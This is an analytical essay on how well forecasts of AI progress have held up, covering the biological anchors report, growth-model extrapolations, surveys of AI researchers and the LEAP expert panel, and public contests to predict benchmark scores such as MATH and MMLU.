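The main evidence of this kind in Karnofsky's case was a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a model the size of a human brain to do the hardest human tasks, and when somebody could afford it. The second estimate extrapolates three trends: algorithms need less computing for the same result, hardware gets cheaper, and developers spend more on their largest training runs. Simon and Vasco report in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* that Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by about 2050 and 80% by 2100, but that Cotra considered anything from 2% to 45% defensible for 2036.

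Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI the way Cotra modelled, and that computing is probably not the only obstacle. He uses Cotra's report to judge which probabilities are hard to defend. Since even extremely large training runs should be affordable by 2060, he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would put the probability at 60–65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because of the burden of proof, which divides the odds by 1.5 to 1.9.

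Cotra's trends can't simply be added to Davidson's prior, because the version of the prior that counts computing already uses price and spending projections from Cotra's draft. A forecaster who starts from the 8% and then raises it because computing will soon be plentiful counts the same trend twice.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

Average income in the most advanced economies has risen by about 2% a year for some 150 years. Transformative AI might make the world economy grow by 100% a year or more, but economies do not seem to change that fast. Extending the recent trend does not predict such a jump.

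Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked at a much longer trend. He used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period growth was faster than exponential, because the percentage rate itself tended to rise as the economy got larger. In its simplest form:

growth rate = a × (world output)^b, with b above zero

A quantity that follows this rule becomes infinite on a definite date, 2047 on Roodman's fitted curve. Output on that curve reaches $500 trillion ten years before that date and about $31 quadrillion one year before. To allow for shocks such as plagues and wars, he added randomness and simulated 10,000 histories. The median date remained 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) reports the same median.

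Explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30% a year, would begin somewhat earlier. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that the median estimate for the first such year in Roodman's model is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky's summary, "explosive growth by 2043-2065", therefore runs from the median to the top of the range and leaves out the years before the median.

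Curves of this type have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model stops applying at some point, though output could still become very large before then.

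### Why growth stopped accelerating

The long acceleration has a plausible mechanism. A machine can be in only one factory at a time, but any number of factories can use the same idea. Doubling workers and machines doubles output, and doubling the level of technology as well quadruples it. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again.

Davidson argues that this loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then raised incomes but not population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, since an economy can turn output into more AI systems. Standard growth models often produce explosive growth under that assumption.

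Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He estimates a more than 30% chance that people build sufficiently capable AI in time and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows if they do, then multiplies the two. The first estimate is based on other AI forecasts, including Cotra's, so the result isn't independent evidence for them. Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow. His report therefore responds to the objection that economics rules out transformative AI, but gives no independent reason to expect it by a certain date.

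Roodman's curve fits modern growth poorly. On the fitted curve, the growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047, or more than 6% for 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. Roodman found the same problem when he refitted his random model to the data up to each date and compared its simulations with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the simulated range, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, highs and lows should not cluster like this.

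The run of high values suggests a structural break, a point at which the process that generated the data changed. Many economists think growth jumped once, around the industrial revolution, instead of rising smoothly for millennia. If so, another jump remains possible, but extending a smooth curve can't predict its date. Davidson thinks the smooth mechanism probably played an important part too. He cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that five isolated regions ranked in exactly the same order by technology level in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. Chance alone would produce this match once in 120 cases, but geography could explain some of it, since Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia.

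### Falling research productivity

Steady growth has also required more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research effort had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Doubling chip density at the usual pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

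This weakens both the case for explosive growth and the assumption that 2% growth will continue. The United Nations expects population growth to slow during this century, which will probably slow growth in the number of researchers. Davidson replies that the models behind his report already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. If AI systems can do research, their number could grow fast enough to outweigh the falling productivity of each one. This reply depends on AI replacing researchers almost completely. If a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks could hold back the whole economy.

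Economists are much more doubtful than Davidson. In the most comprehensive survey he found, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The organisers showed them data only for 1900–2000 and did not ask about explosive growth, and the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey is evidence of specialists' initial views, but not of how they would respond to the argument about AI.

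Slow growth counts most against early dates. If explosive growth were close, some part of the economy should already show signs of it, but the economist William Nordhaus looked and found none. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years of his 2021 report. Karnofsky similarly writes that the lack of acceleration makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. However, national statistics lag and would not yet reflect a change confined to AI companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI was already speeding up research at one such company in 2026.

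### Was AI always just around the corner?

Sceptics also say that enthusiasts have repeatedly predicted human-level AI and always been wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked this claim against histories of the field. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier mistakes. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial uses.

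If Muehlhauser is right, there was only one wave of failed predictions of human-level AI, and sceptics can't count each later boom as another. That wave is still some evidence against new forecasts, because leading researchers took part in it. His review is an informal reading of histories and doesn't score a sample of predictions. Scoring them properly may be impossible, since Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that forecasts looking ten or more years ahead are often too vague to judge. The review is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses all new forecasts because the old ones failed, but it provides no evidence that forecasters have improved.

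A 2021 exchange below Karnofsky's post on biological anchors was about the same issue. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, argued that there were several routes to extremely consequential AI by 2036 and a sceptic had to expect all of them to fail. Karnofsky answered that someone could have made the same argument in 1970 or 1990. Kokotajlo listed what had changed, including GPT-3 and the discovery that a model's performance varies regularly with its size, but admitted that he might have been just as optimistic in 2006. Recent advances are strong evidence that transformative AI is near only if a similar list would have been hard to compile at a time when it was still far off.

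### Checking the sums

Six of the nine sources in Karnofsky's overall summary were Open Philanthropy's own analyses, as he discloses in *AI Timelines*. He notes that outside specialists reviewed most of them, though not Roodman's or Muehlhauser's. Some reviewers disagreed strongly on particular points, but he did not think any had shown that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus.

Simon and Vasco tested whether Karnofsky's probabilities followed from his sources. They fitted distributions to the three sources that gave numerical forecasts: Cotra's report, Davidson's prior and a survey of AI researchers. The results ranged from 8% to 25% for 2036, from 11% to 42% for 2060 and from 18% to 80% for 2100. They judged Karnofsky's forecast reasonable, although his 50% for 2060 is above their range. They attributed the gap partly to their curves, which they had fitted to the 2036 and 2100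 figures and were less accurate in between.

They also criticised him for defining transformative AI too loosely to check the forecast against events, and for not stating how much weight he gave each source. The weights matter a great deal, because Davidson's prior gives 13% for 2060 and Cotra's report gives more than 50%. Simon and Vasco's own rule favours sources with narrower distributions, so it gave 65% of the weight to Cotra's report, 30% to the survey and 5% to Davidson's prior. But narrowness is a poor guide to accuracy, as the energy experts' overconfident cost ranges showed.

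Karnofsky agrees that no expert consensus supports his forecast, and says that no established field studies the question. He argues against waiting for a consensus, because a person who rejects every claim that lacks one would fail to recognise the most important century even while living in it. This is a reason to prepare for transformative AI even if its probability is modest, but it does not make the probability any higher.

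## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

Karnofsky's forecast drew partly on a survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and colleagues ran large surveys of this kind in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a standing group of experts new questions every month. Both projects asked about distant events, such as human-level AI, and nearer ones, and enough time has passed to check some of the answers.

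### Three surveys of conference authors

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the two later rounds. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey went to about 18,500 authors at six venues.

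The main question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller, randomly chosen group was instead asked about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent gave three forecasts, each pairing a year with a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the years in which the average passed 10% and 50%.

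| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| All tasks, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Five out of six people did not reply, so the respondents could have been mostly people enthusiastic or worried about AI. The organisers tried to prevent this in 2023 by describing the topic vaguely in the invitation and paying $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, which is evidence against such people dominating the sample. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the results lean towards academic opinion.

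### How the wording changes the date

Half the respondents estimated the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone (the fixed-probability question). The other half estimated the chance that AI would reach it within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-year question). Both questions ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, and the organisers assigned them at random, so the two groups should have given similar answers.

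The forecasts depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away. The answers of those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The second form had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two to get the published date of 2047. Using only one form would have made that date years earlier or later.

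The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet respondents in 2023 expected machines to reach the occupations milestone 69 years after the tasks milestone, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought specific obstacles to mind.

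The 2023 survey also produced a third estimate, based on how long researchers had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human ability they thought the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human level in their own area. This is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far below the 93 years for all occupations. The method assumes a constant rate of progress, but most respondents thought progress was speeding up.

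### How far the dates moved

The 50% date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years closer in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the others, so the change in the sample does not explain the shift. Nor does the wording, since both forms of the question gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined figure had in 2022.

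If one eventful year can move the forecast date by 13 years, the earlier forecast should have had very wide error bars, and the stability of forecasts before 2022 was not evidence of their accuracy. A large revision is not a fault in itself, because forecasters should change their minds when they learn something.

The dates for all occupations are harder to defend. They moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the dates for all tasks barely changed. They then moved 48 years earlier. It is hard to think of news that would have made automating every job so much more distant without affecting the tasks that make up those jobs. Chance is a more likely cause, because only 97 people answered this question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

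Respondents also disagreed strongly. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do all tasks within 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it to take 74. Averaging many poor guesses can still produce a good forecast if the errors cancel out, but it will not correct an error that most respondents share. The effects of question wording suggest that at least some errors were shared.

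### Scoring the milestones

The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee. Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts nearly seven years later, and judged that the experts had expected AI to reach 9 milestones by then and that it had reached 10. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been 0.26 if the experts had expected each milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long.

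This is a fairly good result for the overall pace of progress, but weaker evidence that the experts knew which milestones would come first. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. If Levermore's figure covers all 32 milestones, a forecaster who knew only that 31% of them would be reached, and gave each one that chance, would have scored 0.21, the same as the experts. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, however.

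The score also depends on one person's judgement of whether loosely worded milestones were met. Levermore first calculated 0.19, then changed his verdicts on two milestones: playing StarCraft and explaining a computer's moves in games.

A 2023 article on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress had been slower than the 2016 respondents expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. The median forecast for laundry, a robotics task, was 5.6 years, or early 2022. The median forecasts for writing a good school history essay and for answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert both fell in early 2026, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both by early 2023.

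Forecasts in the second survey were less accurate on such tasks, even though respondents had six more years of evidence. They answered in mid-2022 and still expected AI to take years to manage the essay and the factual questions, though it could do both within months. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared with 2016.

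The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI would take 33.8 years, until 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. For routinely and autonomously proving theorems worthy of top journals, it was 43.4 years, or late 2059. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. AI that can help with such a problem is very unlikely to be decades behind Putnam contestants. One assisted proof does not show that AI can prove such theorems routinely and autonomously, but 2059 now looks far too late.

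Respondents in 2023 still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem by itself. Levermore's score reflects none of this. In March 2023 a forecast of 2050 for the Putnam counted in the experts' favour, because AI had not yet reached that level. The same exercise would probably give a worse score today.

### A standing panel

Most respondents to surveys of this kind answer only once, few questions have deadlines, and years pass before anyone checks the results. The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) designed it to avoid these weaknesses. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. About 60 superforecasters and a larger sample of the public answer the same questions.

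The panel includes experts who do not build AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 participants in the second round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks. Each question comes with background, past values where they exist, and rules for deciding the answer. Panellists give a probability for each of several dates, or a median with a 25th and 75th percentile, and many explain their reasoning in writing.

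One of LEAP's first questions described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and shorten years of research to days or weeks. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The organisers reported the answers as if they were probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

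*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the share of votes a panellist expects an outcome to receive can differ from the probability they assign to it, even if they reason perfectly. Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Their correct answer to LEAP's question about rapid progress is 25%, even though they give it no chance. The post also argues that many panellists probably misread the long question and gave their own probabilities, in which case the answers mix two quantities.

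The organisers corrected the wording of their report but maintained that the error did not affect its major findings. They had asked about votes because a vote gives a vague scenario a definite outcome to score. The post recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and using separate questions for scoring.

A later dispute was over what a forecast about a benchmark means. Superforecasters expected AI to beat their own score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. The institute's blog called the superforecasters the most "bullish" group. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected that many of them expected an early win for reasons that had little to do with forecasting ability. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and with several AI systems taking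 the test every two weeks, one might eventually beat that score by luck. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute's full report contained the same reservations.

### LEAP's forecasts against results

In late 2025 LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast within a few weeks. A reader commenting on the announcement noted that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, though no more than one each. The rise therefore amounted to only a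 few problems, but the experts knew the starting point and still expected much slower progress.

The panel's forecasts were closer, at least at first, for METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest horizon at an 80% success rate that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

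On 8 May METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was already below this new record, and the experts' median was only 18 minutes above it, with more than seven months of the year left. Because a record cannot fall, the experts' median could be at most 18 minutes too high, but it could be too low by much more. People who answered in the last few days may also have seen METR's announcement.

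The same experts expected the record to reach eight hours by 2030. Their forecasts imply that the trend would continue for the rest of the year, with the record doubling about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December. It would then double only about every three years, roughly a fifth of the earlier speed. Superforecasters expected a milder slowdown, with eight hours in 2028.

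### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. The median expert gave about 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

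The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A little over a year after the survey, AI had helped to do something that the median expert had given only a one in five chance of happening by 2030. The resolution rules make it harder to say whether the forecast failed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians, so a proof from November 2026 cannot count by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed, noticed this rule and gave a 2% probability for 2027, while the experts gave 10%. He will get the better score for that date, even though the proof arrived before it.

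The 2030 question is still open. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems solved before, the prize came more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof to about 2033, and the question would resolve as "no". If the Clay Institute accepts the proof in time and a panel of five specialists agrees that it probably needed AI, the experts' forecast of 20% will have a Brier score of 0.64, compared with 0.36 for Mayland's 40%.

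The forecast for 2040 is a better guide to what experts thought AI could do, because a few years' delay for checking affects it less. Linear interpolation between 20% in 2030 and 60% in 2040 gives 50% in about 2037. If checking takes two to seven years, this suggests that the median expert expected AI to do the mathematics between 2030 and 2035. That was several years too late, but the error is much smaller than those in the 2016 survey.

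Other forecasters were also cautious. The 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a combined median forecast of December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the result, so an assisted proof may not count.

### Does knowing how to build AI help in dating it?

The survey of April and May 2026 also asked about AGI. LEAP defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists, but this time the survey explicitly asked for a probability.

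The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' figures were 80% and 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, so the unconditional medians are later. For the experts, multiplying the 50% conditional chance by 2050 by the 80% chance that it happens at all before 2100 gives a 40% chance by 2050. Their conditional 75th percentile was 2065, which puts the overall probability at 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, since combining two medians does not give the median of the combined forecasts.

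LEAP's date is surprisingly late compared with the 2023 survey, in which conference authors gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task, including physical ones, by 2047. LEAP's less demanding definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a much higher cost, and its panellists answered after another two and a half years of rapid progress. A different mix of respondents and the need for a majority vote may explain the later date, but someone could cite either figure as expert opinion.

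Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses because they are familiar with the technology, but warn that being good at research does not make someone good at forecasting. In their 2016 data, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a respondent expected machines to do all tasks.

LEAP's organisers compared forecasts from computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers on questions about AI progress in the first three rounds. They found statistically significant differences between the groups in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), where chance alone would produce about 5%. On the Millennium Prize question, the median forecast was 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters, who are generalists. Groups that make similar forecasts get similar scores, so a technical background cannot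 have been much of an advantage on these questions.

Knowing a job well may make it seem harder to automate. In 2016, respondents expected surgery to take 31 to 46 years to automate, depending on where they had studied, and AI research to take 80 to 124 years. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, their most common answers were in computing and mathematics. They knew the difficulties of their own work in detail and presumably knew less about those of surgery.

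Knowing what a company is about to achieve is a different kind of expertise. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. The Forecasting Research Institute found that panellists with high forecasts often cited this remark, while those with low forecasts ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One doubter instead quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. The Riemann proof solved a different problem and came four months after the later of Hassabis's two dates. His remark was still a better guide than the panel's median, although he had a commercial reason to be optimistic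 and a single remark doesn't establish a track record.

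## Public contests to predict test scores, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest to predict AI test scores on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the record score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 for 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person for each date.

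### The first year

MATH consists of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Systems must work out each answer, with no options to choose from. Computer science students who worked by hand for an hour on 20 of the problems scored between 40% and 90%. The best system in 2021 scored 6.9%. MMLU was also hard for AI at the time. GPT-3 had scored 44%, and guessing gives 25%.

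The other two tests involve images. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos. The fourth test measures robustness, meaning whether a system can correctly classify small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection after an adversary has altered them to cause mistakes.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
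| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more such intervals about one time in 20. Steinhardt found it worrying that progress fell short only on the robustness test, which was also the only test related to safety. But that result was inside the forecasters' interval, and a shortfall of 3.8 points on one test is weak evidence of a pattern.

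### One paper, one day before the deadline

Almost all of the forecast error on MATH was due to Minerva, a Google language model. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, notes that Google published it on 29 June 2022, the day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although Google mentioned an unpublished result near 20%. If the paper had come out two days later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

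Google built Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical and technical writing. It kept the formulas, which earlier collectors of training text had often thrown away. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It also produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer. This vote alone added almost 17 points, because correct solutions usually agree on one answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones.

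Forecasters in 2021 had almost no trend from which to predict Minerva's score. Few people had tried the test, and one published record wasn't enough to calculate a rate of improvement. The test's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and expected that substantial progress would need better algorithms. They were partly right, since several of Minerva's gains came from new methods, but this didn't help forecasters predict when those methods would arrive.

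A very low score can also hide real progress. Suppose every problem takes five steps and a system must get all of them right. A system that gets each step right 59% of the time solves 7% of the problems, and one that gets each step right 87% of the time solves half. As systems got better at single steps, the score would stay low at first and then rise quickly. LAMBADA, a language test, offered a precedent for such a jump, as its record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had looked for similar cases would have chosen a much wider range for MATH, even with the same central estimate.

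The forecasters missed on MMLU because they expected too little from larger and better-trained language models, not because of Minerva. DeepMind's Gopher had already passed the forecast with 60.0% in December 2021, and its Chinchilla set the record of 67.5% in March 2022.

The platform limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, which may have been part of the problem. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result without this limit, but he was 90% confident that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on its width. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50%, even with four more years. Steinhardt had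 been surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected a score as high as 52% by 2025.

### Adding up the sources of improvement

After this miss, Steinhardt published forecasts of his own for June 2023. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, sets out the reasoning, which came from a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, they listed the ways in which someone could improve on Minerva and guessed how many points each would add:

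| Source of improvement | Expected gain on MATH |
|---|---|
| A better way to choose among many solutions than a simple vote | 8 points, possibly 25 |
| Further training on more mathematical text | about 5 points |
| A base model with a better balance of size and training data | 4 points, if anyone paid for it |
| Better step-by-step prompting | 3–5 points, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | about 2 points, if anyone built it |

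He did not expect all of these to happen. If a large company tried to improve the score, he thought it would most likely rise by about 21 points, to 71%. He put the chance of a gain below 14 points at one in four, and of a gain above 28 points at one in five.

He then allowed for the possibility that nobody would try. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed that papers aimed at mathematics arrived at a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives 6%. He raised this to 12% because a year with few new language models would probably also have few mathematics papers, and because developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

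He then checked his forecast against the trend. He estimated that the record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would lead to 85% by June 2023. Records on other tests had usually slowed after a first large jump, so he assumed 60% of that speed and again got 71%. This agreement gives his forecast only limited support, because the trend was a single jump from 7% to 50% and he chose the 60% by judgement after already arriving at 71%. Finally, he raised his median to 73% because forecasters on Metaculus were at 74%.

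For MMLU, he noticed that Chinchilla held the overall record but Minerva was 20 points better on the science and mathematics subjects, which made up 19 of the 57. A model with the strengths of both would gain a third of 20 points, or 6.7, and score 74.2%. He used that score as his starting point and added about 11 points of further progress, a little less than the past trend, to get 85%. A second estimate, based on smaller, itemised gains, gave 79%. After allowing for a year without a new record, he settled on a median of 82%.

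### What he missed

In June 2023, the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, at the 66th. Both were well within the range he had thought likely. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons.

The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt guessed that a better balance of model size and data had added 4 points, a larger model 5, and more general training data 2. He attributed another 8 to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and subtracted 1 because it had seen much less mathematical text than Minerva. His estimates add up to 18 points, and the actual gain was 19.3.

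He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. He had expected better step-by-step reasoning to come from prompts instead of training. The largest item on his list, a better way to choose among solutions, appeared in the same OpenAI paper and added about 10 points. That gain did not count because the researchers had trained the selection method on data that the rules excluded. A different ruling would have put the result near 80%, still within his range.

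His list was useful because it made him ask what could happen and how much it would matter. But his account of the actual gains is weaker evidence that the method works. OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4, so he guessed the individual figures, knowing the total they had to reach.

### Ranking the forecasters

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last, with the experts and superforecasters of the 2022 tournament in between. The table compares his and Hypermind's median forecasts from July 2022 with two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other a continued trend. The trend baseline adds twelve months of progress to the record score, using the monthly rates Steinhardt calculated.

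| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Continued trend | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Judgement helped most where there was little data to extrapolate. Extrapolating the trend worked as well as Steinhardt's careful reasoning on MMLU, where several models had set records over two years. On MATH, the trend was based on a single jump in scores, and its forecast was 15 points too high.

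Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH. Steinhardt scored them above himself because their distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside their distribution, as it had been the year before. They had until mid-August to update and could have read Steinhardt's forecasts, including his remark that theirs was too low. A participant commenting on *AI forecasting two years in* suggested that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI and that the platform's display of current scores may have lowered their forecasts. The participant also wondered whether some traders had never updated their old forecasts.

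The ranking is based on only two questions, and they were not independent. GPT-4 set the MMLU record and was the basis of the MATH record, so a forecaster who expected one strong new model would have done well on both. Steinhardt and Metaculus were not independent either, because he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards theirs. He was both a contestant and the judge of unclear cases, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy", but neither result was in dispute.

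Metaculus has a less impressive record on AI questions in general. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs of a bias towards predicting faster progress. A March 2023 analysis found that Metaculus's Brier scores were worse on a set of AI questions than on its questions overall.

### The calculator dispute and the later targets

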